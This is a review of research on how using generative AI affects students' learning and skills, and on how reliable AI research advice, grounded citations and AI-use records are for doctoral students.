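The clearest evidence of harm comes from school mathematics. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without it, but 17% worse on the exam that followed. A version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm.

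*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a similar result for 354 people who worked through 15 fraction problems. Those with an AI assistant could type "answer?" and receive a solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these and were less persistent than people who had worked alone. People are unlikely to forget fractions in a few minutes, so the drop probably reflects motivation more than skill. Contractor and Reyes report that people who had asked for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who had asked for answers.

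Programmers' learning also varied with how they used AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar code library, some of them with AI. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain the code it generated did better on a test taken without AI than those who delegated the coding or kept asking it to fix errors. The engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have done better because they were keener to learn.

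Essay writing is closer to what graduate students do, but the evidence of harm is weaker. The Hechinger Report describes a laboratory experiment by Fan and colleagues in summer 2023, in which 117 Chinese students read texts in English, wrote an essay and revised it. Each student had ChatGPT, a human writing coach, a set of checklists or no help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most but learned no more about the topic than the others. They spent less time evaluating their essays and checking what the assignment required, and they often pasted in text from ChatGPT, although the researchers had instructed it not to write for them.

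Fan and colleagues called this "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students leave planning and checking their work to the AI system. But the ChatGPT group did not learn less than the students without help. Students with a human coach also went back to the reading less often, so part of the effect may come from having help of any kind. The experiment tested what students knew about the topic, so it is not evidence that they became worse at writing.

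Kosmyna and colleagues' much-publicised 2025 study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, is weaker evidence still. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided, 18 in each group. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coach not crutch* that the ChatGPT users were less likely to recall a sentence from the essay they had just written, but that the study included no unassisted test of writing skill. The closest it came was a final session in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it and showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than people who had written unaided. Brain connectivity is a poor substitute for an essay score, and only 18 people returned for that session, about nine of them former ChatGPT users, so one or two unusual recordings could have changed the result.

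Contractor and Reyes looked separately at students who had ChatGPT write for them without asking it to explain anything. These students' first essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but when they wrote unaided a week later, they had no advantage. The group had only seven students, and it is uncertain who belongs in it, because an LLM the researchers used to classify the same conversations put 18 students there. Another 20 students had ChatGPT both draft text and explain the subject. They did at least as well on the first test as students who only asked for explanations, so having AI write some text may do little harm to students who also use it to understand the material.

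### Homework over two and a half years

Experiments rarely last long enough to show what happens when students outsource work to AI every week. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. The pupils chose whether and when to start using AI. Six months after starting, those who did had homework scores 18% higher than before and took 45 minutes per assignment, down from 64. Their marks in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20% relative to the trend among pupils who never adopted AI.

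Scores fell by 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the university entrance exam, and the full drop took about two years to appear. Most of the losses were among the roughly 81% of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast with high marks, as they would if AI were doing it. Users who spent as long on homework as other pupils had similar exam results to non-users.

These losses look implausibly large. Monthly marks fell by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a median pupil to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging marks over seven to nine subjects makes the standard deviation smaller, and that the effect within one subject is about half as big. Even that would be very large for educational research. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials of school programmes in which the median effect was 0.10 standard deviations.

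Since no one assigned pupils to use AI, part of the fall may have another cause. A pupil who loses interest in school might start outsourcing homework and stop revising at the same time, and would then do badly in the exam even if they had done the homework themselves. Pupils also reported their own starting dates, although teachers asked them to check when they had registered. The study is good evidence that outsourcing is associated with falling marks over several years, but weaker evidence of how much of the fall AI caused.

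### When AI shows an example

Lira and colleagues found that people can learn to write better from an AI system that does the work in front of them. Their paper, first released as *Learning not cheating*, reports three large experiments with adults recruited online, most of whom had degrees. Everyone first improved a badly written cover letter and read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". In the first experiment, 2,238 people then either practised on a new letter with an AI tool that rewrote text according to the principles, practised without the tool, or did not practise. Finally, they all had seven minutes to improve another letter without AI.

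On a test without the tool, people who had practised with it wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. On another unassisted test the next day, the gap was 0.41 standard deviations. The people who practised with the tool had also spent slightly less time on the practice letter and typed about a quarter as much. Those who practised alone did no better than those who didn't practise.

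The third experiment, with 2,003 people, helps explain why. Some participants could view but not edit a letter the AI had rewritten. They improved as much as those who had used the tool, so the improvement probably came from seeing the example. Writers find a general principle such as "make reading easy" hard to apply until they have seen it done to a similar text.

In the second experiment, 2,997 people drafted a letter and revised it with the AI tool, with Google Search, or with a rewrite and comments from one of 49 professional editors, who had 25 years' experience on average. The AI group did best on the final test, beating the editors' group by 0.20 standard deviations. However, the score measured how well the letter followed the five principles, which the tool had been built to apply, and an editor may improve a letter in other ways. Letters from the AI and editor groups did equally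 well when people who did not know how the writers had practised chose which applicant they would rather interview.

The same objection applies more weakly to the comparison with solo practice, where the AI group's letters won 54% of the comparisons and the solo group's won 50%. So the skill was real, though readers noticed it less than the scores suggest. It was also a small skill. Participants used the tool once, for about four minutes, to tidy up a page of someone else's prose. A doctoral student could likewise learn to write a clearer abstract from an AI revision of her draft. She probably couldn't learn to build an 80-page argument that way, because the finished chapter wouldn't show her which arguments the writer had tried and dropped.

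Neither Lira's participants nor the Middlebury students showed an illusion of learning. Those who had practised with AI rated their own knowledge or skill about the same as the others did. People who had not done this practice misjudged its effect, underestimating it in Lira's study and overestimating it at Middlebury. When Lira and colleagues described the first experiment to 150 people, 65% predicted that solo practice would teach more. The Middlebury students who had worked without AI thought AI would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 percentage points, over six times the actual gain.

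### When AI explains or comments

Most of the Middlebury students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things and wrote the essay themselves. They scored 0.34 standard deviations above the students without AI on the first test and 0.24 above them a week later. Another trial, *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), found no overall effect of AI access on an exam taken without AI. Its 572 students studied a new topic by browsing the web, with AI, or with AI and written guidance on using it. Contractor and Reyes also report that students who pasted heavily from the AI scored below the average of the web-only group.

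Comments on students' own work had little lasting benefit and caused no measurable harm in the trials with school pupils and trainee teachers described earlier.

Students can still come to depend on such comments. *Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,625 students in ten courses who reviewed one another's work. For four weeks, software prompted students to improve reviews that were too vague or too short. It used simple rules and measures of text similarity, so it was much less capable than an LLM. For the next four weeks, some students kept the prompts, some lost them, some got a checklist for monitoring their own reviews instead, and some had both.

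Students who lost the prompts wrote poorer reviews than those who kept them. The checklist made up part of the difference, but adding it to the prompts brought no further benefit. Students had evidently relied on the prompts without making a habit of what they were prompted to do. But every student started with prompts, so there was no comparison group that had always reviewed without them, and the students who lost them may have been no worse at reviewing than if they had never had help. This dependence is a reason to keep the tool or teach the habit differently, but it isn't evidence of skill erosion.

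Among the closest comparisons available is a randomised trial with law students, who are graduate students in the United States. Daniel Schwarcz discusses it in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Students who used AI early in an exercise did better when they later worked without it. The legal material was new to them, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. The researchers still warned that lawyers who delegate their reasoning for long periods may lose the skill or fail to develop it.

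In the longest randomised trial, Autor and colleagues gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms access to an AI tool for three months. According to Autor, in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the tool was specialised for drafting and critiquing patent claims, and the lawyers were trained to use it. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that lawyers who had used the tool outperformed the others by 0.32 standard deviations on a test without AI at the end of the trial. Some of this advantage may come from the training.

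### Why do the results conflict?

| Trial | Participants | What the AI did | Time of unassisted test | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 school pupils | Solved mathematics problems | Same session | 17% worse |
| Liu and colleagues | 354 people | Solved fraction problems | Immediately | Worse |
| Franco and colleagues | 572 students | Helped them study a new topic | After studying | No overall difference |
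| Lira and colleagues | 2,238 online adults | Rewrote a cover letter | Same session; next day | 0.38 SD better; 0.41 SD better |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Mostly explained a new topic | Same session; a week later | 0.28 SD better; 0.21 SD better |
| Autor and colleagues | 133 patent lawyers | Drafted and criticised patent claims | After three months' use | 0.32 SD better |

SD = standard deviations. Lira's figures are for the comparison with people who practised alone.

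The age of the AI system does not explain the pattern. Bastani's pupils used GPT-4 in 2023 and the Middlebury students used GPT-4o, both well behind current models. All of this is early evidence. Stronger models explain better, but students can also hand more of their work to them, so they could widen the gap between the two kinds of use.

Effort explains some of the differences, but less than one might expect. How much a student learns depends on how long she works and how much she learns per minute. The Chinese pupils cut their homework time from 64 minutes to 45, so they would have had to learn 42% more per minute to learn the same amount, but copying an answer from a chatbot teaches almost nothing. Lira's participants spent 4.17 minutes practising alone and 3.73 with AI, so the AI had to raise their learning rate by only 12% to make up for the shorter practice, and a good example apparently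 raised it by much more.

At Middlebury, students with and without AI spent the same total time, because there was little else to do in the laboratory. AI shifted about 5% of that time from writing to reading and searching, which probably helped the students who used it on a test of facts. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside a laboratory may use AI to save time, so their result doesn't show that wider use of AI will raise learning. A doctoral student who saves a day on a literature review might use it to read more papers or to finish the thesis sooner.

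*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) tested the role of effort more directly with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help, and the researchers varied what each request cost. People asked for more help when it was cheap. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and those who put more independent effort into the puzzles improved more. People also looked more capable with AI than they later proved to be without it. Those who found the puzzles hard may have asked for more help, but the researchers' statistical model allowed for differences in initial ability.

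How much an example can teach depends on the task. Lira and colleagues point out that one good letter shows the principles of good writing, whereas the final answer to a mathematics problem often doesn't show how to reach it. Research involves both kinds of task. When AI revises a student's clumsy paragraph, she can see what clear writing looks like. But when it recommends a particular statistical model, she learns little about how to choose one next time unless she asks why and can judge the reply.

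Prior skill may decide whether someone can learn from what the AI produces. In Autor's trial, the lasting gain was concentrated among senior lawyers, who did 0.45 standard deviations better without AI than their counterparts. Contractor and Reyes report that junior lawyers did not improve on average. An experienced lawyer can probably see why a drafted claim is good or bad, while a beginner may only see that it looks professional. But people in Lira's experiments gained about as much whatever their initial writing skill, and high-achieving pupils in China lost the most, perhaps because they had been learning the most from their homework. Expertise may matter more when the AI's work is hard to judge.

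Incentives also differ between the trials. The Middlebury students knew they would take a test, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes, so they had a reason to understand the topic as well as produce an essay. Pupils doing weekly homework get their marks at once, while the exam is far away. Guidance alone may not be enough to change this. Franco's written guidance reduced the pasting of questions into the AI but did not raise exam scores. However, unassisted scores did rise in four of six experiments that steered people towards more active use, including one that required them to take notes.

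The delay before the test also matters, though the evidence is mixed. Lira's effect was just as large after a day, and the Middlebury gain shrank after a week, but that could easily be chance. People in both studies had used AI only once. Strömberg and colleagues found small losses in the first month that grew with continued use, and they argue that short experiments therefore underestimate the harm. Autor's three-month trial found a benefit, so prolonged use does not inevitably cause harm. But the lawyers had a specialised tool, training in how to use it and professional responsibility for the result, whereas the pupils had a chatbot and wanted to finish their homework.

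### Losing a skill or never forming it

Most of these experiments can't detect the loss of existing skills, because participants were learning something new. Shen and Tamkin's lower-scoring engineers had learned less than other engineers about a library they had never used before. The same is true of school pupils who learn a mathematics topic less well.

The colonoscopy study described earlier is the best-known sign of skill loss among established professionals, but it had no comparison group. Autor's trial had one, and senior lawyers who had used AI did better without it than colleagues who had never had the tool. The trial therefore deserves more weight on whether a few months' use must erode an expert's skill, and it found no such loss among patent lawyers. But writing a patent claim differs greatly from spotting a growth on a screen, and a skill could survive three months of partial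 disuse and still decline over several years.

Other results show no lasting effect. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people performed better with AI, then returned to their earlier level once it was removed. That is a good outcome for someone who already has the skill and only wants to save time, but it means that a student learned nothing from the practice.

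The junior lawyers' results are more worrying. According to The Signal, they included more good outcomes and more poor ones than the results of juniors without AI. Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn AI assistance into lasting ability. If so, a department whose students perform as well on average as they did before AI might have some who now learn faster and others who are not learning the basics.

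### What can be inferred about graduate students?

The existing trials don't show how prolonged AI use affects doctoral students' skills. The trials with master's-level trainee teachers and law students studied suitable groups but were short. The patent lawyers used AI for long enough but already had jobs. In *AI Dependency vs. Doctoral Identity*, Storey reviewed 47 sources on doctoral students and AI and warned that AI could weaken students' critical thinking and independence, but offered this as an interpretation, not proof of cause. Much of that literature consists of surveys and policy documents. Fan's experiment, one of the few empirical studies that Storey links to all the main risks, lasted a single assignment and found no loss of learning. Graduates' careers can't provide the missing evidence either, because students' plans may affect how much they use AI.

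A student who has an LLM write her discussion sections will probably not get much better at writing them. In every setting where researchers compared ways of using AI, people who handed over the task learned less than those who asked for explanations or hints. Differences in motivation partly confound this comparison, but the randomised trial in Turkey supports the same conclusion. A student who writes her own draft and then studies how an LLM would revise it is unlikely to lose any skill, and may learn something about style.

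The trials are a poor guide to the harder parts of research. Gross and colleagues argue that much of a scientist's ability is tacit and comes from slow, hands-on work in which things repeatedly go wrong, and a 35-minute exercise includes little of that. A doctoral student who lets an LLM diagnose each failed analysis may get a result sooner but miss the experience of working out what went wrong. A test of factual knowledge would not show what the student had missed. It is unknown whether reading good explanations can replace that experience.

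Doctoral students may also do better than school pupils, because they chose their subject and have to defend the thesis in person. But they also face deadlines, and their supervisors see the text more often than the work behind it, which encourages them to finish a chapter now and put off learning how to write one. The risk is probably greatest in tasks that a student is doing for the first time and will have to do alone later. A student who has published two papers can let an LLM draft a third methods section and lose little, but one who has never written a methods section is in the same position as the junior lawyers and should expect less lasting benefit from the same help.

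## Can an AI system advise on the next step in a research project, and does grounding help?

Current AI systems can propose many sound next steps for a research project, but they are less reliable at identifying which one suits a student's thesis. Grounding, which makes a system base its answer on retrieved documents that the student can check, helps more with facts than with choosing a step. Students often ask for such advice. Among the 79 AI users in Saito and colleagues' survey of MBA students, 73% had consulted AI when stuck on the thesis, and 62% had used it to develop research questions or claims.

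### A larger study that answers the wrong question

Suppose the student with the quiz study has compared two sections of the statistics course, with 60 students in each. The section with weekly quizzes averaged 4 marks higher in the exam. With a standard deviation of 12 marks, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3, so the result is inconclusive. She asks an LLM what to do next, and it recommends repeating the comparison next year with 200 students in each section. If the difference stayed at 4 marks, the interval would narrow to between 1.6 and 6.4.

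Running a larger study is standard advice for an inconclusive result, but here a different teacher taught each section. A larger study would measure the combined effect of the quizzes and the teacher more precisely, but it would not separate them. The result would now be statistically significant, so the advice would seem to have worked, and the problem might go unnoticed until an examiner objected.

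A better next step might be to look at how each teacher's students did before the quizzes began. That depends on whether the university kept the marks, her ethics approval covers them and the exam has stayed the same. The larger study would also be hard to carry out if the course runs once a year and her funding ends in ten months. Her examiners may also expect her to adjust for students' earlier grades, a well-known standard in the field that isn't in any handbook.

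A good current model would probably have raised the problem if she had mentioned the two teachers. But she would have to realise that this detail matters, and she is still learning to judge that. She also can't easily check the advice afterwards, because she will run only one of the two studies and can't compare them the way she could compare a corrected paragraph with her original.

Experienced researchers also change course often. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to reconstruct 13,271 decisions from the code histories of 599 machine-learning papers. By the end of the recorded history, the researchers had replaced 12.1% of these decisions and dropped another 11.5% without a clear successor. An abandoned experiment may still have been worth trying, so these percentages are not error rates, and it is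 difficult to mark a next step right or wrong even in hindsight.

### How good are the suggestions?

AI-generated research ideas can seem better as proposals than they prove to be when carried out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to spend about 100 hours each carrying out a randomly assigned idea about language processing. An LLM (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored them out of 10, both as proposals and as finished projects.

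| Source of idea | Effectiveness: proposal | Effectiveness: finished project | Overall: proposal | Overall: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human experts | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the LLM's ideas fell significantly more between the two reviews. The finished projects' scores did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that the LLM's ideas were worse. It suggests that students should give less weight to their first impression of an AI proposal.

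Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones are very good at choosing experiments when they are given the problem. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts directed experiments on eight machine-learning problems, while a separate AI system wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed, on average, less than half the computing time that the best expert on each problem took to reach the same score. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick, easily verified results, and doctoral students rarely have problems like that.

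The results are more mixed when a model also has to choose the question. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers and asked for small follow-up experiments. Other AI systems then attempted all 415 proposals and judged the results. They rated 194 proposals (47%) sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. A model's first choice out of five was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but it was not clearly better than the experiment the model had written down first. A student who asks for five ideas may therefore get two or three good ones, but shouldn't rely much on their ranking. Even the 47% is provisional, because Kanke had no human judges.

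Models' preferences can also depend on irrelevant details. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), eight models chose between possible directions for a project, and some choices changed with the order of the options. A student can test for this by shuffling the list and asking again.

Asking a model whether a plan is sound may be even less informative. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 1,099 proposals from machine-learning papers, with the results removed. The models approved 92% of the proposals from papers that reviewers had rated sound, but also 74% of those from papers rated unsound. If half of a student's plans are sound, a model's approval raises the chance that a given plan is sound only from 50% to 55%. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the unsound proposals,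 but also only 36% of the sound ones.

The reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, so some of their objections may not have been apparent from the proposals. But on 327 proposals that experts judged from the plans alone, the models approved 65% of the unsound ones. GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 at spotting unsound plans, approved 35% of them under the ordinary prompt. Stronger models have appeared since. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time on which of two AI safety proposals was better, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The test used 92 pairs, which gives the 60% a margin of error of about ten points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

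These tests also leave out many of the constraints that made the larger quiz study a bad idea. *Idea2Plan* (2025), a test of research planning, excludes timelines, logistics and human expertise because an LLM cannot easily determine them, though a supervisor would ask about all three.

*Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graduate class at the University of Arizona in which seven first-year doctoral students used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on original projects in autumn 2025. All seven finished a draft paper, though none was ready to submit, and about half thought the LLMs had saved them time. Many found that the models could not give detailed enough steps for answering an open question in a few months. The models also made simplifying assumptions without mentioning them, and sometimes made up a measurement's uncertainty,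 setting it at 10% of the measured value. One student found the suggested next steps helpful, but another worried that less experienced researchers might accept each one without thinking deeply.

### How grounding works

Grounding can supply some of the missing context. Suppose the student asks whether she may use exam marks from earlier years. A grounded system would handle the question in five steps:

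1. It searches a collection of documents, such as the university's policies, her ethics approval and her supervisor's notes.
2. It selects the passages that seem most relevant.
3. It gives those passages to the LLM along with her question.
4. The LLM writes an answer that cites a passage for each claim.
5. The student, or another program, opens the citations and checks that the passages support the claims.

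Susnjak and colleagues propose this kind of collection for doctoral supervision, with each answer linked to its sources, but they have only designed the system. The main advantage of grounding, as *Verified, not generated* (2026) explains for course materials, is that a checker can compare the answer with a known set of documents.

Each step can go wrong. The search might find the original ethics approval but miss a later amendment, or the LLM's answer might leave out an exception in the passage it cites. The table shows how much grounding can help with different errors.

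| Error | Example in the quiz study | Does grounding help? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A theory from a paper that does not exist | Yes, if the system cites only documents it has retrieved |
| Outdated rule | Last year's policy on student data | Yes, if someone keeps the collection up to date |
| Poor source | A real but badly designed study of quizzes | Only if someone screens the collection |
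| Misread passage | "May help weaker students" becomes "helps students" | Only if someone opens the passage and notices |
| Bad inference from a true fact | Other studies had 400 students, so hers needs 400 | Hardly, since every citation can be correct |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, distinguishes whether a claim is true from whether the cited source supports it. A source can support a false claim by making the same error. The survey describes automatically checking whether sources support claims as an unsolved problem.

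A system also cannot retrieve what nobody has written down. There may be no document showing that the two sections had different teachers, and many of a field's standards may also be unwritten unless a supervisor puts them into notes or a standing instruction.

Human review can catch some errors that remain after grounding. *AdvisorX* (2025) describes an academic advising chatbot that answers from official university sources and sends every draft to a human adviser before the student sees it. This review is sensible for questions about rules, but busy supervisors would struggle to check every answer.

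The tests of soundness also suggest that literature search does not fix poor judgement. Ho and colleagues tried an evaluator that could search published research, and it too overrated flawed plans. A model can find out what others have done and still misjudge whether an experiment can test its hypothesis.

### Invented and misused references

Invented references, which grounding should prevent, are still common. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers and in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. Some real references match no database entry because they contain misprints or cite obscure sources, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its pre-LLM level. By August 2025, this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social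 sciences, law and humanities. A thesis with 200 references would contain about one invented reference at the arXiv rate and four at the SSRN rate. Zhao and colleagues estimated a 2025 total of 146,932 invented references across the four collections.

Inexperienced authors seem more likely to include invented references. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained them had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers. Students can't count on reviewers to catch these mistakes, because 85% of the invented references in a set of biology preprints remained in the journal versions. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

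The rate kept rising as more AI systems gained the ability to search, but more people were also using LLMs, some perhaps without search, so the rise doesn't show that search fails. Direct tests suggest that search helps a great deal. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 13 LLMs invented between 14% and 95% of the references they produced. *BizSage* (2026) reports no invented references among 894 from the research system it introduces, and five and two from two rival systems. However, about 40% of the real papers cited by one rival came from unrelated fields. The two tests used different tasks, so comparing their results gives only a rough idea of how much search helps.

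A real reference can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than invented references and harder to detect. In the astronomy class, about 20% of the citations, links or summaries were false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a 2025 telescope study of young stars in a nearby galaxy, but both links it gave led to a book chapter on the outer disks of galaxies that mentioned neither the stars nor that galaxy. One student made checking easier by asking the LLM which section of each paper its information came from.

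### METIS, an AI research mentor

Kumar, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built METIS, an AI research mentor, to help undergraduates turn an idea into a paper. To ground its advice, METIS searches the literature and a collection of guidance on doing research. It also checks methods and remembers the student's constraints. It estimates which of six stages the student has reached, from having no idea yet to preparing a submission, and gives advice for that stage.

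Kumar and colleagues wrote 90 prompts, 15 for each stage, and had three LLMs compare METIS's answers with those of two general systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The judges preferred METIS to Claude in 71% of cases and to GPT-5 in 54%. With so few prompts, the 54% could easily be chance. The gains were largest in the last three stages, when the prompts came with a paper for the system to read. They were modest in the first two, when students are still choosing a question and a first experiment.

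This did not test grounding, because GPT-5 and Claude could also search the web and documents. Only METIS could search the research advice, yet it beat GPT-5 less often when it did so (7 of 15 comparisons) than when it did not (40 of 66). Kumar and colleagues think that METIS searched the advice mainly for vaguer, harder questions, which may explain the difference.

LLM judges can compare answers, but their ratings don't show whether anyone learned more or did better research, because no student carried out the plans. Si and colleagues' experiment shows how much opinions of a plan can change once someone carries it out. LLM judges may also share the weaknesses of the LLMs they assess, such as a tendency to approve flawed plans.

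Kumar and colleagues also used LLMs to simulate students and score the answers. They weighted the score 35% for whether the student could act on the advice, 25% for clarity, 25% for fit with her constraints, and 15% for how much more confident she would feel. None of these criteria measures whether the advice is right. A clear but mistaken plan to recruit 400 students could score well, and the confidence it gave the student would raise the score further. The simulation also includes only the constraints in the prompt, so it misses problems that a real student might find halfway through the project, such as data that lack a variable she needs.

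Fifty human testers gave METIS an average helpfulness rating of 4.2 out of 5, and 90% said they would use it again, but the test had no comparison group. The evaluation did not cover laboratory work or ethics review. To find out whether METIS helps students learn, researchers would have to randomly assign students to METIS or another system and later have them plan a study without AI. Experts could also assess the finished projects, without knowing which system each student had used, to test whether METIS improves the research.

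The "experiment card" in METIS seems particularly worth testing. METIS is instructed to have students fill one in before a study, stating which result would disprove the hypothesis and when to stop. A student who filled one in for the larger quiz study might notice that no result could separate the effect of the quizzes from that of the teachers.

### A research assistant for MBA theses

In a survey by Saito and colleagues at Waseda University, thesis writers compared GAMER PAT, a specialised assistant, with other AI tools they had used. GAMER PAT treats research as a serious game and tries to deepen students' questions and expose their unstated assumptions. Of the 83 respondents (36% of those invited), 35 made the comparison.

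Overall, 17 of the 35 students thought GAMER PAT was better and three preferred other AI. Students preferred it by 15 to 5 for deepening the inquiry and by 18 to 5 for organising the structure and writing, while the rest saw no difference or could not say. The result for deepening the inquiry would no longer have been statistically significant if one student had switched from GAMER PAT to other AI.

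At least ten of the 35 had not listed GAMER PAT among the tools they used, so some may have had little experience of it. Two of the survey's four authors also developed GAMER PAT. Students who disliked it may have stopped using it early and left the questions blank. Even a clear preference would be weak evidence that a specialised assistant leads to better research. The survey also can't isolate the effect of grounding, because the tools students compared with GAMER PAT included NotebookLM, which answers from documents that the user supplies.

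Follow-up interviews with eight of the students suggest that some had learned to question AI advice. They asked what was wrong with an argument, got a second opinion from another model, or treated strong agreement as a reason to probe further.

### Do visible citations make people check?

Most people rarely open the sources that an AI system cites. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots in a user study. Users checked references most often with ChatGPT, but even there they hovered over only about 22% and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found signs of verification in the chat records of only 7 of 36 students, although these records would not show a search in a library database.

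*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people who checked an answer's citations trusted it less. When the citations were random, people who checked them trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Checking may have made people more sceptical, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

Two direct tests are more encouraging. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), online volunteers judged a chatbot's claims about data. Compared with no explanation, citations linking to the steps of the analysis tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims less so. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas source citations were associated with less over-reliance.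 Citations that make mistakes easy to see therefore seem to help people judge when to rely on an answer.

Sources can mislead people when they only appear to support the answer, as with the doctors who resisted wrong advice much less often when they thought a cited source backed it. None of these experiments tested graduate students deciding what to do next in their own projects. The student with the quiz study could open every source behind the advice to recruit 400 students, find that earlier researchers had used large samples, and become more convinced. She would be more likely to catch the mistake by asking what else could explain a four-mark difference.

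## Do logs and disclosure of AI use reduce over-reliance?

No study shows that logging or disclosing AI use, on its own, preserves a student's skills. The best evidence is for one part of some logs, the written reason for each decision. In a randomised test by Tao and colleagues, writing these reasons led students to accept fewer flawed suggestions. People who ask for records of AI use hope for at least three effects. A record might let a supervisor trace how a student produced a text, discourage misuse because someone could find out, or make the student think about each suggestion while keeping the record. A record could have one of these effects without the others. For example, software that recorded every keystroke could trace a text in detail without making the student think about the suggestions.

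### Four kinds of record

A supervisor who reads only the finished chapter can't see the student's decisions about AI. The Virginia Tech dissertation *Understanding How Students use ChatGPT in Writing and How Instructors Perceive it* (2026) set out to address this problem. Suppose the student with the quiz study has an LLM revise a paragraph of her discussion chapter. She could leave four kinds of record.

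| Record | What her supervisor could learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement ("I used ChatGPT to edit Chapter 5") | Which tools she used, and roughly for what | Which sentences changed, and whether she checked them |
| Saved conversation | What she asked for, and whether she challenged the replies | What she did with the replies, and any other tools |
| Decision log | What she accepted or rejected, and how she explains it | Suggestions she left out, and whether she wrote the reasons at the time |
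| Keystroke or version history | When each passage appeared, and often whether she typed or pasted it | Her reasons, and AI text she retyped from another screen |

Some studies combine chat logs with keystroke logs. For *NIRVANA* (2026), researchers built an editor with ChatGPT inside it that saved students' questions, the replies and every keystroke, with timestamps. They could see when a student asked for help and how the reply entered the essay, but only if the student stayed in the editor.

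*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) analysed 869 sessions in which researchers edited an abstract. The sessions averaged about 270 edits each, and few supervisors could read that much detail. *IRIS* (2026) turns keystroke logs into a version history that writers can explore, mainly to help them reflect on their own process.

### What a decision log looks like

The entry below is a made-up example for one sentence in the quiz student's discussion chapter.

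| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original | The section with weekly quizzes averaged 4 marks higher in the exam, although this may reflect chance or the teacher rather than the quizzes. |
| AI suggestion | Split the sentence and be more direct: "Weekly quizzes raised exam marks by 4 points. This supports their wider use." |
| Decision | Modify |
| Confidence | 4 out of 5 |
| Reason | The suggested version is shorter but claims that the quizzes caused the difference. Different teachers taught the two sections, and the confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3, so chance could also explain it. I split my long sentence in two, as the LLM advised, but kept both alternative explanations because an examiner would ask about them. |
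| Final text | The section with weekly quizzes averaged 4 marks higher in the exam. Chance or the difference in teachers could explain this. |

Her supervisor can check this reason against the results and ask about it. A reason such as "the AI overstated the finding, so I adapted it to my context" would fit almost any paragraph, so the supervisor would learn very little from it.

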